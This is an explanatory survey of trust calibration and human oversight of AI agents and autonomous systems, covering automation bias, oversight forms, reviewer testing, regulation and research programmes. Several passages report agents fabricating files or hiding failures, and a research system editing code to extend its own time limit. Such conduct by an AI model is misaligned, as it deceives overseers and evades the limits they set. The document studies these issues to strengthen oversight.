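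Trainers have to choose how many failures to include in practice runs. If five out of ten runs end in failure, the Beta model with equal weights gives a trust of 6/12, or 0.5, even if the system succeeds 99% of the time in real use. Trainees therefore need to learn what failures look like and how rare they are. Leaving failures out is also risky. In one study from the 2023 survey, people rated a system that had dropped from 100% to 80% reliability as less reliable than one that had been at 80% throughout.

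### Prompts to think first

Cognitive forcing makes people stop and think instead of accepting an answer automatically. The system may ask for the user's own answer before showing its advice, impose a delay, or ask why the advice might be wrong. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to medicine and aviation, where checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" serve the same purpose. Unlike a confidence display, these methods give users no new information about the system, so they work only if users already know enough to spot a mistake when they look for one.

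In an experiment in the same paper, people who had to consider why an AI's suggestion might be wrong over-relied on it significantly less than people who saw ordinary explanations. But users often found the most effective prompts frustrating or cumbersome. In everyday work, unlike in a paid study, they may click through such prompts or turn them off.

Forcing can also fail outright. *AI Watchdog* cites an experiment in which 373 participants judged the risk that psychiatric patients would become violent. Three forcing methods failed to reduce the bias that the AI's recommendations introduced, particularly among the people who probably need the help most, those who do not enjoy effortful thinking.

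A prompt to think first can make people more sceptical in general without showing them where scepticism is useful, as the slightly larger discrimination loss in Fogliato and colleagues' re-arrest experiment suggests. Thinking first also takes time, so the prompt suits a radiologist better than a driver who has ten seconds to take over.

### Systems that adapt to the user

People can stop noticing a confidence display or a warning that never changes. An adaptive system intervenes only when the user seems to be relying on it too much or too little. Wischnewski and colleagues describe work in which Okamura and Yamada showed people a cue when they relied on a system that was currently inaccurate or ignored one that was currently accurate. These people performed better than those who constantly saw information about the system's performance.

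To do this, a system needs running estimates of its own trustworthiness and of the user's trust. Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi (2026), in *CRiDiT*, built a chatbot that calculates both. At each step of a conversation:

1. **The software estimates the machine's trustworthiness, M, from 0 to 1.** A human observer records an event, such as a flaw or a correction, and scores its severity. The software divides the evidence into support for "trustworthy", support for "untrustworthy" and an undecided part, and combines this with earlier evidence. M is the support for "trustworthy" plus half the undecided part. At the start these are 0.85 and 0.15, so M is 0.925.
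2. **It estimates the person's trust, H, on the same scale.** A questionnaire provides the starting value. After each response, the software updates H from whether the person accepted the answer, which has a weight of about 85%, and from the person's ratings, which have a weight of about 15%.
3. **It calculates the gap, H − M, and compares it with a threshold.** The threshold was 0.06 for legal tasks, 0.07 for financial ones and 0.08 for hiring. A gap above the threshold counts as over-trust, and a gap below minus the threshold counts as under-trust.
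4. **It intervenes if the gap is too large.** The user sees a fixed message, which for over-trust is a reminder to check the output because the system can make mistakes. The language model may also receive an instruction to explain or correct its answer.

One participant without legal training produced these values:

| Step | Event | H | M | H − M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Starting values | 0.658 | 0.925 | −0.267 |
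| 3 | Observer introduces a flaw | 0.658 | 0.730 | −0.072 |
| 4 | Participant's trust rises | 0.876 | 0.730 | +0.146 |
| 5 | Observer introduces a second flaw | 0.876 | 0.492 | +0.384 |
| 6 | Participant's trust falls | 0.650 | 0.492 | +0.158 |
| 8 | Chatbot corrects its answer | 0.695 | 0.730 | −0.035 |

The peak at step 5 occurs partly because the software lowers M before the participant has seen the flawed answer and updates H only afterwards.

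Ding and colleagues recorded 144 steps in 15 sessions, each with a different participant. When the fixed warning appeared alone, H stayed the same on 21 of 26 over-trust steps. Many chatbots carry a similar warning, and this result gives little reason to expect it to reduce over-trust much. Corrections narrowed the gap in all six over-trust cases where the chatbot made them, while explanations that added background narrowed it in one of four.

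The corrections narrowed the gap because the observer counted each one as evidence in the machine's favour, which raised M. They did not narrow it by making people trust the chatbot less, and H rose in three of the six cases. Background explanations could not raise M under the scoring rules, so the two methods were not compared on equal terms. Fixing a wrong answer is useful, but these six cases do not show how to make an over-trusting person more careful.

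The observer also decided when to intervene, often after a participant's trust had dropped, and scored the chatbot by judgement rather than by measuring its accuracy. The researchers themselves chose the formulas that turned those scores into M, and nobody has tested whether 0.7 on one scale is equivalent to 0.7 on the other. Ding and colleagues present the study as a test of the software, not of its effect on users.

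It did expose faults in the design. The starting value of M came from the language model's score on a general knowledge test and was higher than every participant's starting H. All 15 sessions therefore began in "under-trust", although participants on average reported a fairly positive attitude to the chatbot. The thresholds were so low that 103 of the 144 steps called for an intervention. Legal tasks had the strictest threshold because the researchers considered them the riskiest, yet they triggered interventions least often because the gaps there happened to be smaller.

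In their next version, Ding and colleagues want to collect the evidence for M automatically and randomize the type and timing of interventions. They could then compare M with faults they introduced themselves and find out whether an intervention changes people's trust or only the machine's score.

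## How people oversee autonomous systems

A user with well-calibrated trust can still be harmed if she cannot stop a system when she sees it going wrong. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) distinguishes forms of human oversight by how closely the person is involved. A human "in the loop" takes an active part in the system's work, a human "on the loop" supervises and steps in only when necessary, and a human "in command" makes high-level decisions about what the system does. Many policies use "human in the loop" for all of these, so readers learn little from the term about what the person can do.

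### Five forms of oversight

Suppose a company has an AI agent, a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks through other software, and gives it the job of paying suppliers. An employee could oversee the agent in five ways:

| Form of oversight | What the overseer sees | Time available | What the overseer can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior approval | Each proposed payment | As long as the payment can wait | Approve, change or refuse it |
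| Live supervision with a veto | The agent's steps as it takes them | Seconds or minutes, until the payment is final | Cancel the payment or take over |
| Handling of exceptions | Only the cases the agent passes on | Until the bill is due | Decide the case |
| Later audit | Records of past payments | Days or weeks | Try to recover money, change the agent's instructions |
| Authority to shut down | Alarms, complaints or a run of errors | Until the losses become serious | Stop the agent altogether |

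Prior approval allows the most careful check of each payment, but only if there are few enough requests to read. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes "approval fatigue", in which users receive so many requests that they stop reading them closely. The agent may also do something different from what the overseer approved. Experienced software developers often treat an agent's plan as a reliable guide to its actions, although an agent can change its plan when it encounters an error.

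A person supervising an agent live sees its actions directly, but agents act faster than people can review what they do. Passi and Singh (2026) point out in *The Oversight Fallacy* that a pause button is useless to someone who cannot tell what the agent has done or when to press it.

Handling only the exceptions takes an employee much less work, because the agent deals with routine bills alone. This arrangement fails when the agent does not recognise an exception. For example, a forged invoice that matches a real order looks routine, so the employee never sees it. Recruitment software can create a similar gap. If managers look only at the applicants it scores highly, nobody checks whether it rejected good ones. *Meaningful human involvement*, from the UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, states that human involvement has to cover every candidate to count as a safeguard.

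An auditor has time to investigate, but by then the money may be gone. Audits also depend on records. In the computational biology laboratory that Passi and Singh studied, agents sometimes appeared to complete a task when they had taken a shortcut or used misaligned data, which the researchers found only by examining the work behind the result. Such records are often missing. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) examined 24 systems that automate parts of scientific research. Developers had released the code for 83% of the systems, but had released the random seeds or execution traces needed to reproduce a run for only 38%.

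Shutting the agent down limits the damage from errors that nobody understands yet. But it may leave payments half finished, and the employee may hesitate because stopping the agent also stops every legitimate payment. Like an automatic fallback, a shutdown is useful only if the system has a safe state to stop in.

Companies can combine these forms of oversight. The agent might need approval to pay new suppliers but pay small regular bills on its own, with its records audited every month. The overseer can then focus mostly on the payments that would be hardest to reverse.

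### Information, competence, time and authority

In all five forms of oversight, the overseer needs information about what the system is doing, the competence to judge it, and enough time and authority to act.

It is difficult to get reliable information about an AI agent because much of it comes from the agent itself. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which agents concealed failures, for example by fabricating files or substituting other material for sources they could not reach. An overseer who reads only the agent's summary would not notice these failures. A log that the surrounding software keeps and the agent cannot edit is better evidence of what the agent did.

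People competent enough to oversee autonomous systems are becoming harder to find. Human experts answer about 65% of questions correctly on GPQA, a test of doctoral-level science, while the leading model scored about 94% in 2026, according to the World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026). An overseer who would get an answer wrong on her own can still check a calculation or a quotation, but she cannot judge the system's answer just by comparing it with hers.

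Checking a model's answers can even make oversight worse. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) gave people long answers from GPT-4 and let them research the claims online. People were more confident in the answers after the research, including when the answers were wrong. In another experiment, with 192 participants and a model that was right 75% of the time, showing people the model's arguments for both possible answers helped only on questions the model had got wrong, and there was no overall benefit. Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed an earlier study in which people working with a model had beaten both the model and people working alone. This was probably because people knew some facts the model did not, an advantage the researchers expect to shrink as models improve.

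The time condition can be written as a test:

time to notice + time to understand + time to act < time until harm

The driver of the motorway car has ten seconds to take over. If the driver takes two seconds to look up from the phone, six to understand the roadworks and three to steer safely around them, the car crashes one second before the driver finishes, even though the driver did everything correctly. An average takeover time under ten seconds isn't enough, because a slow driver or a confusing road could still push the time over the limit.

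Designers can shorten the time an overseer needs to respond or lengthen the time before harm occurs. A clearer alarm helps the overseer notice and understand a problem sooner. A company whose agent makes payments can delay harm by holding every large transfer for a day before it becomes final. If neither is possible, as when a car has half a second to start braking, designers have to assign the task to an automatic monitor.

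Crick (2026) writes in *Human rights in the loop* that a reviewer needs both permission and practical power to act on an independent judgement within the time available. An employee whose manager counts how many payments she approves per hour has a reason not to use her veto. Passi and Singh warn that overseers without real control can become "moral crumple zones", who take the blame for failures they could not have prevented.

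### One supervisor and many machines

Much of the economic benefit of autonomy comes from letting one person supervise several machines. Researchers who study human-robot interaction call the maximum number the fan-out, and estimate it as

fan-out = NT/IT + 1

Neglect time (NT) is how long a machine can work acceptably without attention. Interaction time (IT) is how long the supervisor needs to get it ready to work alone again. If delivery robots can run for nine minutes and then need one minute of help, the supervisor can help nine others while the first is running. The fan-out, the number of robots one supervisor can manage, is NT/IT + 1, which here is 9/1 + 1 = 10.

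This is an upper limit, because it assumes that the robots need help one at a time. Both times might instead vary randomly around the same averages, following the exponential distribution that queueing models commonly use. A robot that needs help would then wait about two minutes on average for the supervisor, even though she is idle about a sixth of the time. If a stuck robot blocks a road and has to move within a minute, ten robots are too many. With five, the average wait falls to about half a minute, but some robots will still wait longer than a minute.

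The formula also leaves out the time it takes to switch between robots. If the supervisor needs an extra 30 seconds to work out where each robot is and what it was doing, the interaction time rises to 1.5 minutes and the fan-out falls to seven. The formula also assumes the robots' problems are unrelated. When a storm or a faulty software update stops all ten at once, the last one waits nine minutes for help.

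Even with perfect timing, a supervisor with ten robots would have no time during her shift to rest or to notice something unusual happening across the whole fleet. A company that staffs its control room from the formula alone is therefore assuming that nothing will go wrong.

### The ironies of automation

Even one reliable machine can be hard to supervise, for reasons the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Designers automate a task partly because they consider people unreliable, but they leave people with whatever they could not work out how to automate. The operator also has to take over when something has gone wrong, which requires more skill than usual, despite having had less practice.

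Bainbridge also drew on vigilance research, which found that after about half an hour, even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention on a display where very little happens. A reviewer who checks 200 payments a day from an agent that makes one error in a thousand will see an error about once a week. If the agent's error rate falls tenfold, she will see one about every ten weeks. Passi and Singh likewise argue that highly reliable agents can be harder to oversee than unreliable ones. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

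Later research on pilots partly supports her account of lost skills. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) summarises a 2014 study by Casner and colleagues, which found that pilots' manual skills remained largely intact, while automation had done more damage to their ability to keep track of the situation, diagnose failures and decide what to do next. These are also the abilities an overseer of an AI agent needs most.

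Automation bias is the tendency to assume that a machine's answer is correct and to pay too little attention to evidence against it. It can affect people who are fully alert. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues measured it in 27 radiologists who read 50 mammograms. For each image, the radiologists saw a suggested category on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. They believed the suggestions came from an AI, but the researchers had chosen them and made 12 wrong. The first ten were correct, which gave the radiologists some reason to trust the system.

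| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Radiologists' experience made a large difference to their accuracy when the AI's suggestion was wrong, but little when it was right. Even the very experienced radiologists misclassified more than half of the images with a wrong suggestion. A hospital therefore can't assume that its radiologists will catch most of an AI's mistakes, particularly after a long run of correct suggestions.

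### Whether AI agents wear down their overseers

Mitchell and colleagues argue that AI agents make Bainbridge's problem worse, to the point where "oversight degrades the overseer". In their account, the user of an agent has to do her own work and supervise the agent at the same time. The agent produces more plans, tool calls and explanations than she can read, so she falls back on shortcuts, such as assuming that code is correct because it passes its tests. Because the agent does the work, she gets less practice at it, and her ability to judge it declines. Someone who learns a job with an agent may never acquire that ability.

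Language-model agents add a feedback loop that Bainbridge's industrial operators did not face. Developers often train language models on human ratings and may treat a reviewer's approval as a sign that the agent did well. A tired reviewer is more likely to approve a confident summary that is easy to skim. If developers train on those approvals, the next version of the agent may write more such summaries, which would make careful review even harder. Mitchell and colleagues present this loop as a risk, and each part of it is plausible, but they do not report an experiment that observed the whole loop.

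The evidence for lost skills is also weaker than their slogan suggests. The best-known field study looked at colonoscopy, in which doctors search for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. After hospitals introduced AI assistance, experienced doctors' detection rate in procedures without the AI fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. Margondai and colleagues list several objections. The study covered only 19 doctors, the patients before and after differed in ways that affect detection, and the number of adenomas found per procedure did not fall significantly. A real loss of skill would probably have reduced that number significantly too.

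Mitchell and colleagues also cite a study that recorded the brain activity of people writing essays and found weaker connectivity in those who used a language model. The study had 54 participants, and other researchers have since criticized its analysis. By contrast, reviews of classroom studies on an older tool, the calculator, found that it improved students' problem-solving skills. Margondai and colleagues consider it an open question whether AI that does the reasoning itself will have a different effect. For now, there is stronger evidence that people miss a machine's errors than that using the machine makes them worse at finding errors.

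Mitchell and colleagues' remedies would be useful in either case. Some change the moment of review:

- The reviewer records her own decision before she sees the agent's.
- The software asks what evidence would change her mind before it accepts an important approval.
- The agent finishes a logical unit of work and presents all the changes together, so that she can judge them in context.
- Automatic checks deal with anything that needs no judgement.

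The first two are forms of cognitive forcing, which has had mixed results in experiments and which users often dislike.

Employers can also change the reviewer's job by scheduling breaks, rotating reviewers between tasks and having them regularly do the work without AI. They can choose reviewers who know the subject and do not benefit from an approval, and drop targets that reward speed. Mitchell and colleagues recommend using several of these measures together. Breaks, rotation and audits still work when the reviewer is too tired to notice that her judgement is getting worse.

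Mitchell and colleagues also answer three objections. The first is that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. Their answer is that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the user is supposed to authorise as they happen. The second is that better explanations and logs will solve the problem. They partly agree, but point out that reading explanations takes attention, which reviewers are already short of. The third is that better-aligned agents will not need overseers. Their answer is that agents trained on the approvals of inattentive people will learn to satisfy inattentive people. This is a good argument against training on approvals, but a weaker one against training methods that check results independently.

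A company can limit human review to decisions that are high-stakes or hard to reverse. This answers the more radical criticism that human review is pointless. Tech Policy Press' *Human in the loop systems are no panacea for AI accountability* argues that if a company employed enough people to review every decision as carefully as if it were their own, it would not need the automation, but this is true only of reviewing everything.

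The best argument for keeping a human reviewer starts with the fact that tests can't cover everything an agent might do, because nobody can list it all in advance. A reviewer may also know things that the agent doesn't, such as that a supplier rang yesterday to warn about forged invoices. Even a weak reviewer catches some errors. The inexperienced radiologists were right on a fifth of the images with a wrong suggestion, and a fully automatic system would have got all of those images wrong. A person affected by a decision can also ask a human reviewer to explain it and to change it.

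A reviewer can add errors as well as remove them. The radiologists gave a wrong answer on about a fifth of the images where the suggestion was right. An ineffective reviewer may also make everyone else less careful. In a 2022 study cited by Crick, Ben Green examined 41 policies that prescribe human oversight of government algorithms. Green argued that the policies often assume abilities people do not have, and that this can give false reassurance about flawed systems. Keeping a reviewer is therefore easiest to justify when someone measures how many errors the reviewer catches.

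### Testing the reviewer with planted errors

A record of approvals can't provide that measurement. Suppose a reviewer approves 99% of an agent's proposed payments and refuses 1%. If she never refuses a good payment, the share she refuses is

share refused = e × d

where e is the share of payments that are wrong and d is her detection rate, the share of wrong payments that she catches. A refusal rate of 1% could mean that 1% of the payments were wrong and she caught all of them. It could also mean that 10% were wrong and she caught one in ten. If the agent made no errors that week, a careful reviewer and one who approved everything unread would leave identical records.

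The time a reviewer spends on each payment can hint at whether she is reading it. Mitchell and colleagues suggest watching for reviews that get shorter while the approval rate stays the same, or that take no longer when the agent's work becomes more complicated. But reviewers also get faster as they become more skilled, and someone who isn't reading can leave a page open for a minute before clicking.

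A better method is to plant a known number of errors. The company mixes 50 false invoices in with the real ones and blocks payment on any false ones the reviewer approves. If she catches 40, her detection rate is 80%. With 50 planted errors, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 66% to 90%, so a small test can distinguish a careful reviewer from one who approves almost everything, but not a good reviewer from a slightly better one.

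The share of planted errors the reviewer caught also gives an estimate of how many real errors she missed. If she caught about 80% of the planted errors and refused 16 payments that were actually wrong over the same period, there were about 20 wrong payments and she missed about four. The tester also has to count the good payments she refused, because someone who refused every payment would catch all 50 planted errors.

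This estimate depends on how closely the planted errors resemble real ones. If they are easier to spot, the reviewer will look better than she is. They also cover only the kinds of error that someone thought of, which an automatic monitor may already catch. Planting makes errors more frequent, too. In 5,000 payments with a real error rate of one in a thousand, there would be five real errors and 50 planted ones. The reviewer would come across errors eleven times as often as usual, which would probably keep her more alert. This helps while the planting continues, but the measured rate would not apply to a reviewer who never sees planted errors. Airport security services use the same method on a large scale, adding images of fake weapons to X-ray pictures of real bags.

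Mitchell and colleagues suggest that a reviewer who misses a planted error should get a break, a different task or retraining. They also warn that employers could use the results for surveillance, and that a measure tends to lose its value once people work towards it. Reviewers who fear for their jobs may learn to recognise the planted errors instead of looking for real ones.

Reviewers may also use AI to do the review for them. McClune (2026), in *Under the EU AI Act, the human in the loop*, recounts a report by the news site 404 Media that several contractors who graded ChatGPT's answers for OpenAI lost their jobs for using AI to do the grading. Planting errors to test reviewers would not necessarily expose this, since an AI might catch them as well as a person would.

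### Legal requirements

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The measures have to suit the risk, the system's autonomy and its context. As far as is appropriate, the people in charge must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for signs that it is malfunctioning;
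- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the system's output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- stop it with a button or a similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

When a system identifies someone remotely from biometric data such as their face, at least two competent people must separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. Article 26 requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

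These articles cover information, competence and authority fairly well. But they set no minimum decision time or detection rate for reviewers, so a company could give a trained reviewer a stop button and 20 seconds per case and still argue that it complies. Requiring people to be aware of automation bias is also a weak protection if awareness does little to reduce it.

None of this applies yet. The rules for high-risk systems were due to start taking effect in August 2026, but Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports that the EU postponed them in an amendment that came into force on 27 July. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for standalone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI that is part of a product. The delay is meant to leave time for technical standards, which could fill some of the gaps in Article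 14.

The UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, whose members come from both Houses, began an inquiry into AI and human rights in July 2025 and published its report, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*, in September 2026. The report concluded that having a human in the loop is not enough to make human involvement meaningful. Crick explains that the committee wants anyone who reviews an automated decision to be informed and independent enough to form a view that isn't simply shaped by the system's output. The radiologists in Dratsch's experiment would have struggled to meet that standard, because they saw the suggestion together with the image.

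The committee also objected that AI developers can too easily pass liability on to the organisations that use their systems, which are often in a worse position to prevent harm. *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers* (Rijo, 2026) lists the committee's main proposals, which include a dedicated AI law, an independent regulator, prior approval for systems that pose a high risk to human rights, and a ban on very powerful systems that could cause widespread serious harm, including by evading human control. A regulator would have to approve high-risk systems before anyone could supply or use them, which would supplement a reviewer's approval of individual decisions. The proposals have no legal force. The government had two months to respond, and Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights* reports that the deadline passed without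 any commitments.

An overseer's legal power to stop a system does little if the system can get around the limits she sets. Passi and Singh describe a 2024 test in which Sakana AI gave a system that automates research a time limit for each experiment. When experiments ran over, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster. Training a model to respect limits should make this less common, but it may not work in every situation. A limit or stop command is more dependable if the model has no access to it, for example because a separate program ends the experiment or cancels the model's right to make payments.

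## How research programmes define human-machine team performance

Software proofs, confidence displays and stop commands each improve one part of how a person and a machine work together. Research programmes that combine such methods must also decide how to judge the human-machine team, in which people and autonomous systems share a task and succeed or fail together. The programmes give the human different roles, and each role leads to a different measure of performance.

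### Separate research on trust and verification

*DoD Autonomy Roadmap* (Bornstein, 2015) presented the US Defense Department's plan for autonomy research, which had a budget of $149 million that year. The plan had four technical areas. Calibrated trust was a goal of the area on human-machine interaction, while verification belonged to the area on testing, which had its own leaders. The other two covered machine perception and reasoning, and teams of many machines.

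The two groups defined success differently. The interaction researchers wanted soldiers to understand a machine's behaviour and have confidence in it across a range of conditions, mainly by having the machine show what it was doing and why. The testing researchers wanted evidence traceable from requirements through design to field trials, and reusable arguments that a system was safe. But interaction researchers need the testers' results to know how much confidence is justified. The plan recognised some of this overlap, listing communication between humans and machines among the difficulties of testing and a single integrated assurance argument among its long-term aims.

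Trust remained a small part of the department's research, although it funded some experiments on the subject, including a series on a simulated robotic mule that accompanies a squad of soldiers. Konaev, Huang and Chahal (2021), in *Trusted Partners*, searched the department's 2020 research budget and found the word "trust" in 18 of 789 components on autonomy and 11 of 287 on AI. The search understates the relevant work because many other components mentioned reliability, transparency or similar properties. Konaev and colleagues argue that defence researchers preferred to improve features of the machine because trust is hard to measure.

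### Programmes that start from assurance

The Computing Community Consortium, which brings together American computing researchers, held a series of workshops on autonomy in 2019 and 2020. The first finding of the resulting report, *Assured Autonomy* (Topcu, Bliss and colleagues, 2020), is that "no good can come from autonomy without proper assurance".

Topcu and colleagues treat the human as part of what needs assurance. They point out that coordination between a system and its operator can cause failures, and they want the people affected to help specify and assess systems. They also want assurance arguments to include the conditions they cover and to be updated when those conditions change. The goal is for autonomy to "amplify, augment, enhance, and empower humans", but they do not explain in their findings how to measure whether it does. A car could pass every safety check without making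 its driver any better off. They call for new benchmarks and a network of research institutes, because in 2020 the United States had no coordinated national programme on assurance.

The UK put £33 million into the Trustworthy Autonomous Systems programme, which consisted of large projects on topics such as security and resilience, and a hub to coordinate them. In *Trustworthy Autonomous Systems through Verifiability*, Mousavi, Cavalcanti and colleagues (2023) describe the verification project, which began in November 2020. They want to verify a system's "beneficiality" (whether its decisions are for the user's benefit) as well as its reliability, because they consider reliability undesirable in a robot that intends to hurt people.

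The researchers' long-term vision is a "verified autonomy store", like an app store for robot components. The store would check each component when a developer submitted it and after every update. Buyers would receive the software with models of its behaviour, the properties it satisfies and the evidence. By 2022 the store had not been built, but they had designed languages for describing such properties and the places where a robot can work, built monitors that look for anomalies during operation, and verified some rules for autonomous vehicles. They were testing their methods on a firefighting drone and a robot arm that helps people dress.

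Mousavi and colleagues expect people to be more likely to trust a robot if someone can prove that it always works reliably and for their benefit. This is plausible for an engineer who reads the proof, but a patient being dressed by the robot arm will probably judge it by how it moves. The project would therefore also need experiments with patients to find out whether verification changes their trust.

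### Defining trust and trustworthiness together

*Verifiably Safe and Trusted Human-AI Systems* (2023), a research agenda presented at a symposium on trustworthy autonomous systems, proposes first finding out what different groups of people mean by trusting a system, and then applying formal methods on that basis. For example, passengers might say that they would trust a car only if it warned them before changing lanes. Engineers could turn this into a requirement for a signal at least three seconds beforehand and verify it with a model checker. The agenda treats safety and trust as key to widespread adoption. But passengers might still not trust a car that met every condition they named, because people do not always know what will reassure them.

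A group that formed around a seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science, tried to define both sides in the same terms. Liebherr, Enkel and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Calibration of Trust and Trustworthiness in AI-Enabled Systems*, make each concept depend on a user u, a system s and a scenario r:

- Trust is the user's belief that the system will behave as expected in a scenario that involves risk and uncertainty.
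- A system is trustworthy in a scenario if it meets the user's requirements for that scenario.

If T is the level of trust and W the level of trustworthiness, calibrated trust means that

T(u, s, r) = W(u, s, r)

Trust in the system as a whole is calibrated only if every user's trust matches the system's trustworthiness in every scenario. With 20 kinds of driver and 50 road situations, a researcher would have 1,000 pairs to compare. This would reveal a driver like Ben, whose average trust is right but who expects too much in snow. Trust and trustworthiness can also change as sensors age, developers update software and users gain experience. Verification before delivery and a single training course are therefore not enough to keep trust calibrated.

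These definitions have two problems. First, a system either meets its requirements or doesn't, whereas trust comes in degrees, so comparing trust with trustworthiness requires a common scale. Liebherr and colleagues review many measures of trust and of properties such as robustness, privacy and fairness, but the measures have different units. Second, trustworthiness depends on what users think to require. The Mach-E could count as trustworthy for a driver who had never thought about whether, at 75 mph, it would brake for a stopped car.

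### Four views of the human

The programmes' different measures of performance make more sense when matched to the role each one gives the human:

| View of the human | Measure that follows | What the measure can miss |
|---|---|---|
| A user whose trust must be won | Adoption: how many people use the system, and how often | Whether they are right to use it |
| A part of the system to be tested | Joint reliability: how often human and machine together do the task correctly | Conditions that the test left out |
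| A partner with complementary skills | Mission results: whether the team achieves its purpose | Damage and near misses along the way |
| A safeguard | Failures caught: the share of the machine's failures that the human stops | How many failures there are, and what the monitoring costs |

Most programmes combine several of these views. The University of Maryland's Applied Research Laboratory for Intelligence and Security (ARLIS) held a workshop on testing military AI in January 2021, and the workshop's report, *Should you Rely on That AI?*, contains the first three views.

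**Winning the user's trust.** ARLIS describes attempts by DARPA, the Defense Department's research agency, to automate the planning of air operations. The military's planning centres never adopted the tools. According to anecdotal reports, operators did not understand or trust the plans the tools produced. ARLIS treats this as a costly failure but does not say how good the plans were. If the plans were bad, the operators were right not to adopt the tools.

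ARLIS recommends testing human and machine together as one system, in conditions like those of real use. Testing only the algorithm's speed and precision can miss extra work for the operator, who may have to supervise the machine, correct it and take on other tasks that managers assume there is now time for. Developers could build simulated operators to find such problems early, but ARLIS says these should never completely replace tests with real operators. A system that keeps learning after delivery would need testing throughout its life.

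In *Autonomous Aerospace Systems Research & Development Priorities* (2025), the American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics (AIAA), a professional society, treats the machine as a partner whose skills complement the human's. The machine contributes speed and can make decisions on a large scale, while the human deals with the unexpected. To work with the machine, the human has to know what it is doing, why, and what it will do next.

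In *Enabling Novel Collaborative Control Paradigms between Humans and Machines*, Neogi, Graydon and colleagues (2025) warn that giving humans and machines the tasks each does better can go wrong because tasks depend on one another. A machine may hold a steady course better than a pilot, but a pilot who never steers may not know enough about the aircraft's situation to take over. Neogi and colleagues, most of whom work at NASA, call this setting the human up for failure.

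Neogi and colleagues study electric aircraft that take off vertically and could serve as air taxis. They argue that designers cannot foresee every hazard and that people are currently the main protection against the unforeseen ones. They cite a study of major incidents in which pilots prevented a possible catastrophe. Equipment malfunctions were a threat in 55% of the incidents, and in over 45% of those cases the pilots had no checklist or procedure for the malfunction. The study shows that pilots can improvise successfully, but not how often they succeed, because it selected incidents that ended well.

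A pilot also cannot protect against some failures. If the software that controls the rotors of an eight-rotor aircraft fails completely, the pilot may be unable to do anything. Neogi and colleagues therefore say that designers should count on a pilot's response only if the pilot has the time, awareness and skill to carry it out.

### What NASA's projects found about the human safeguard

NASA funded three university and industry projects on how to assure human-machine teams. In the first, researchers at Pennsylvania State University simulated a day of cookie deliveries by drone, with five aircraft making 60 flights. One aircraft had a deteriorating battery, and if nobody noticed, it would eventually take off without enough energy to finish its flight. The researchers varied who had which information and when they checked it. The team did not detect the problem perfectly under any arrangement,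 and all the monitoring added to its workload. The agents were models, so the results reflect how the work was organised but not human problems such as boredom.

The second project, led by Collins Aerospace, included the human in the verification. The researchers modelled a pilot and a software co-pilot together, specified what each had to do, and used formal methods to check that the team met its safety requirements. The co-pilot also learned how large a sensor error had to be before the pilot wanted an alert. The learned preferences settled after about 35 training trials, and the co-pilot gave fewer false alarms when it could learn separate preferences for different phases of flight. But it learned from scripted responses, and a real pilot may be less consistent.

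The third project, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, looked for failures that arise between team members. For example, a pilot and an autopilot might each leave a turn to the other, or both might try to make it. The researchers extended an existing hazard analysis method to search systematically for such unsafe combinations. They also examined 101 interactions in aerospace systems and found that systems not yet in service tended to share control in more complicated ways than those already flying. This suggests that these failures will become more important, although the sample came mostly from research on teaming and may not represent the industry.

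All three projects had ended by December 2024. The British and American programmes described above published their accounts in 2025 or earlier, so these do not show what is still running in 2026. Neogi and colleagues wrote in May 2025 that NASA was still collecting data on pilots using automated controls, and that nobody could write good standards for these teams until more of the basic research was done.

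### Where the measures conflict

Suppose an army replaces the software that plans routes for its supply convoys. The newer planner makes fewer dangerous errors, so the crews get used to accepting its routes and check them less carefully. These invented figures are for 1,000 routes:

| | Older planner | Newer planner |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous errors | 100 | 10 |
| Errors the crew catches | 80 | 2 |
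| Errors that get through | 20 | 8 |

The crews would probably prefer the newer planner, so it would do better on adoption. Joint reliability also rises from 98% to 99.2%, and more convoys arrive. But crews catch only 20% of the newer planner's failures, compared with 80% of the older one's. If enemy jamming caused another 100 errors with either planner, and crews caught the same shares as before, 40 errors in total would get through with the older planner and 88 with the newer one. An army that tested only in normal conditions would choose the planner that is more dangerous under attack.

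The share of failures caught is also a poor measure by itself. In normal conditions, crews catch four times as large a share with the older planner as with the newer one, but they also miss more than twice as many errors. A developer could even raise the share by adding mistakes that any crew would notice.

Adoption conflicts with joint reliability whenever people use a system more than they should. A friendlier voice might persuade more crews to use the planner without improving its routes. ARLIS considers too much trust as serious a problem as too little, so it recommends asking whether people use a system appropriately as well as whether they use it.

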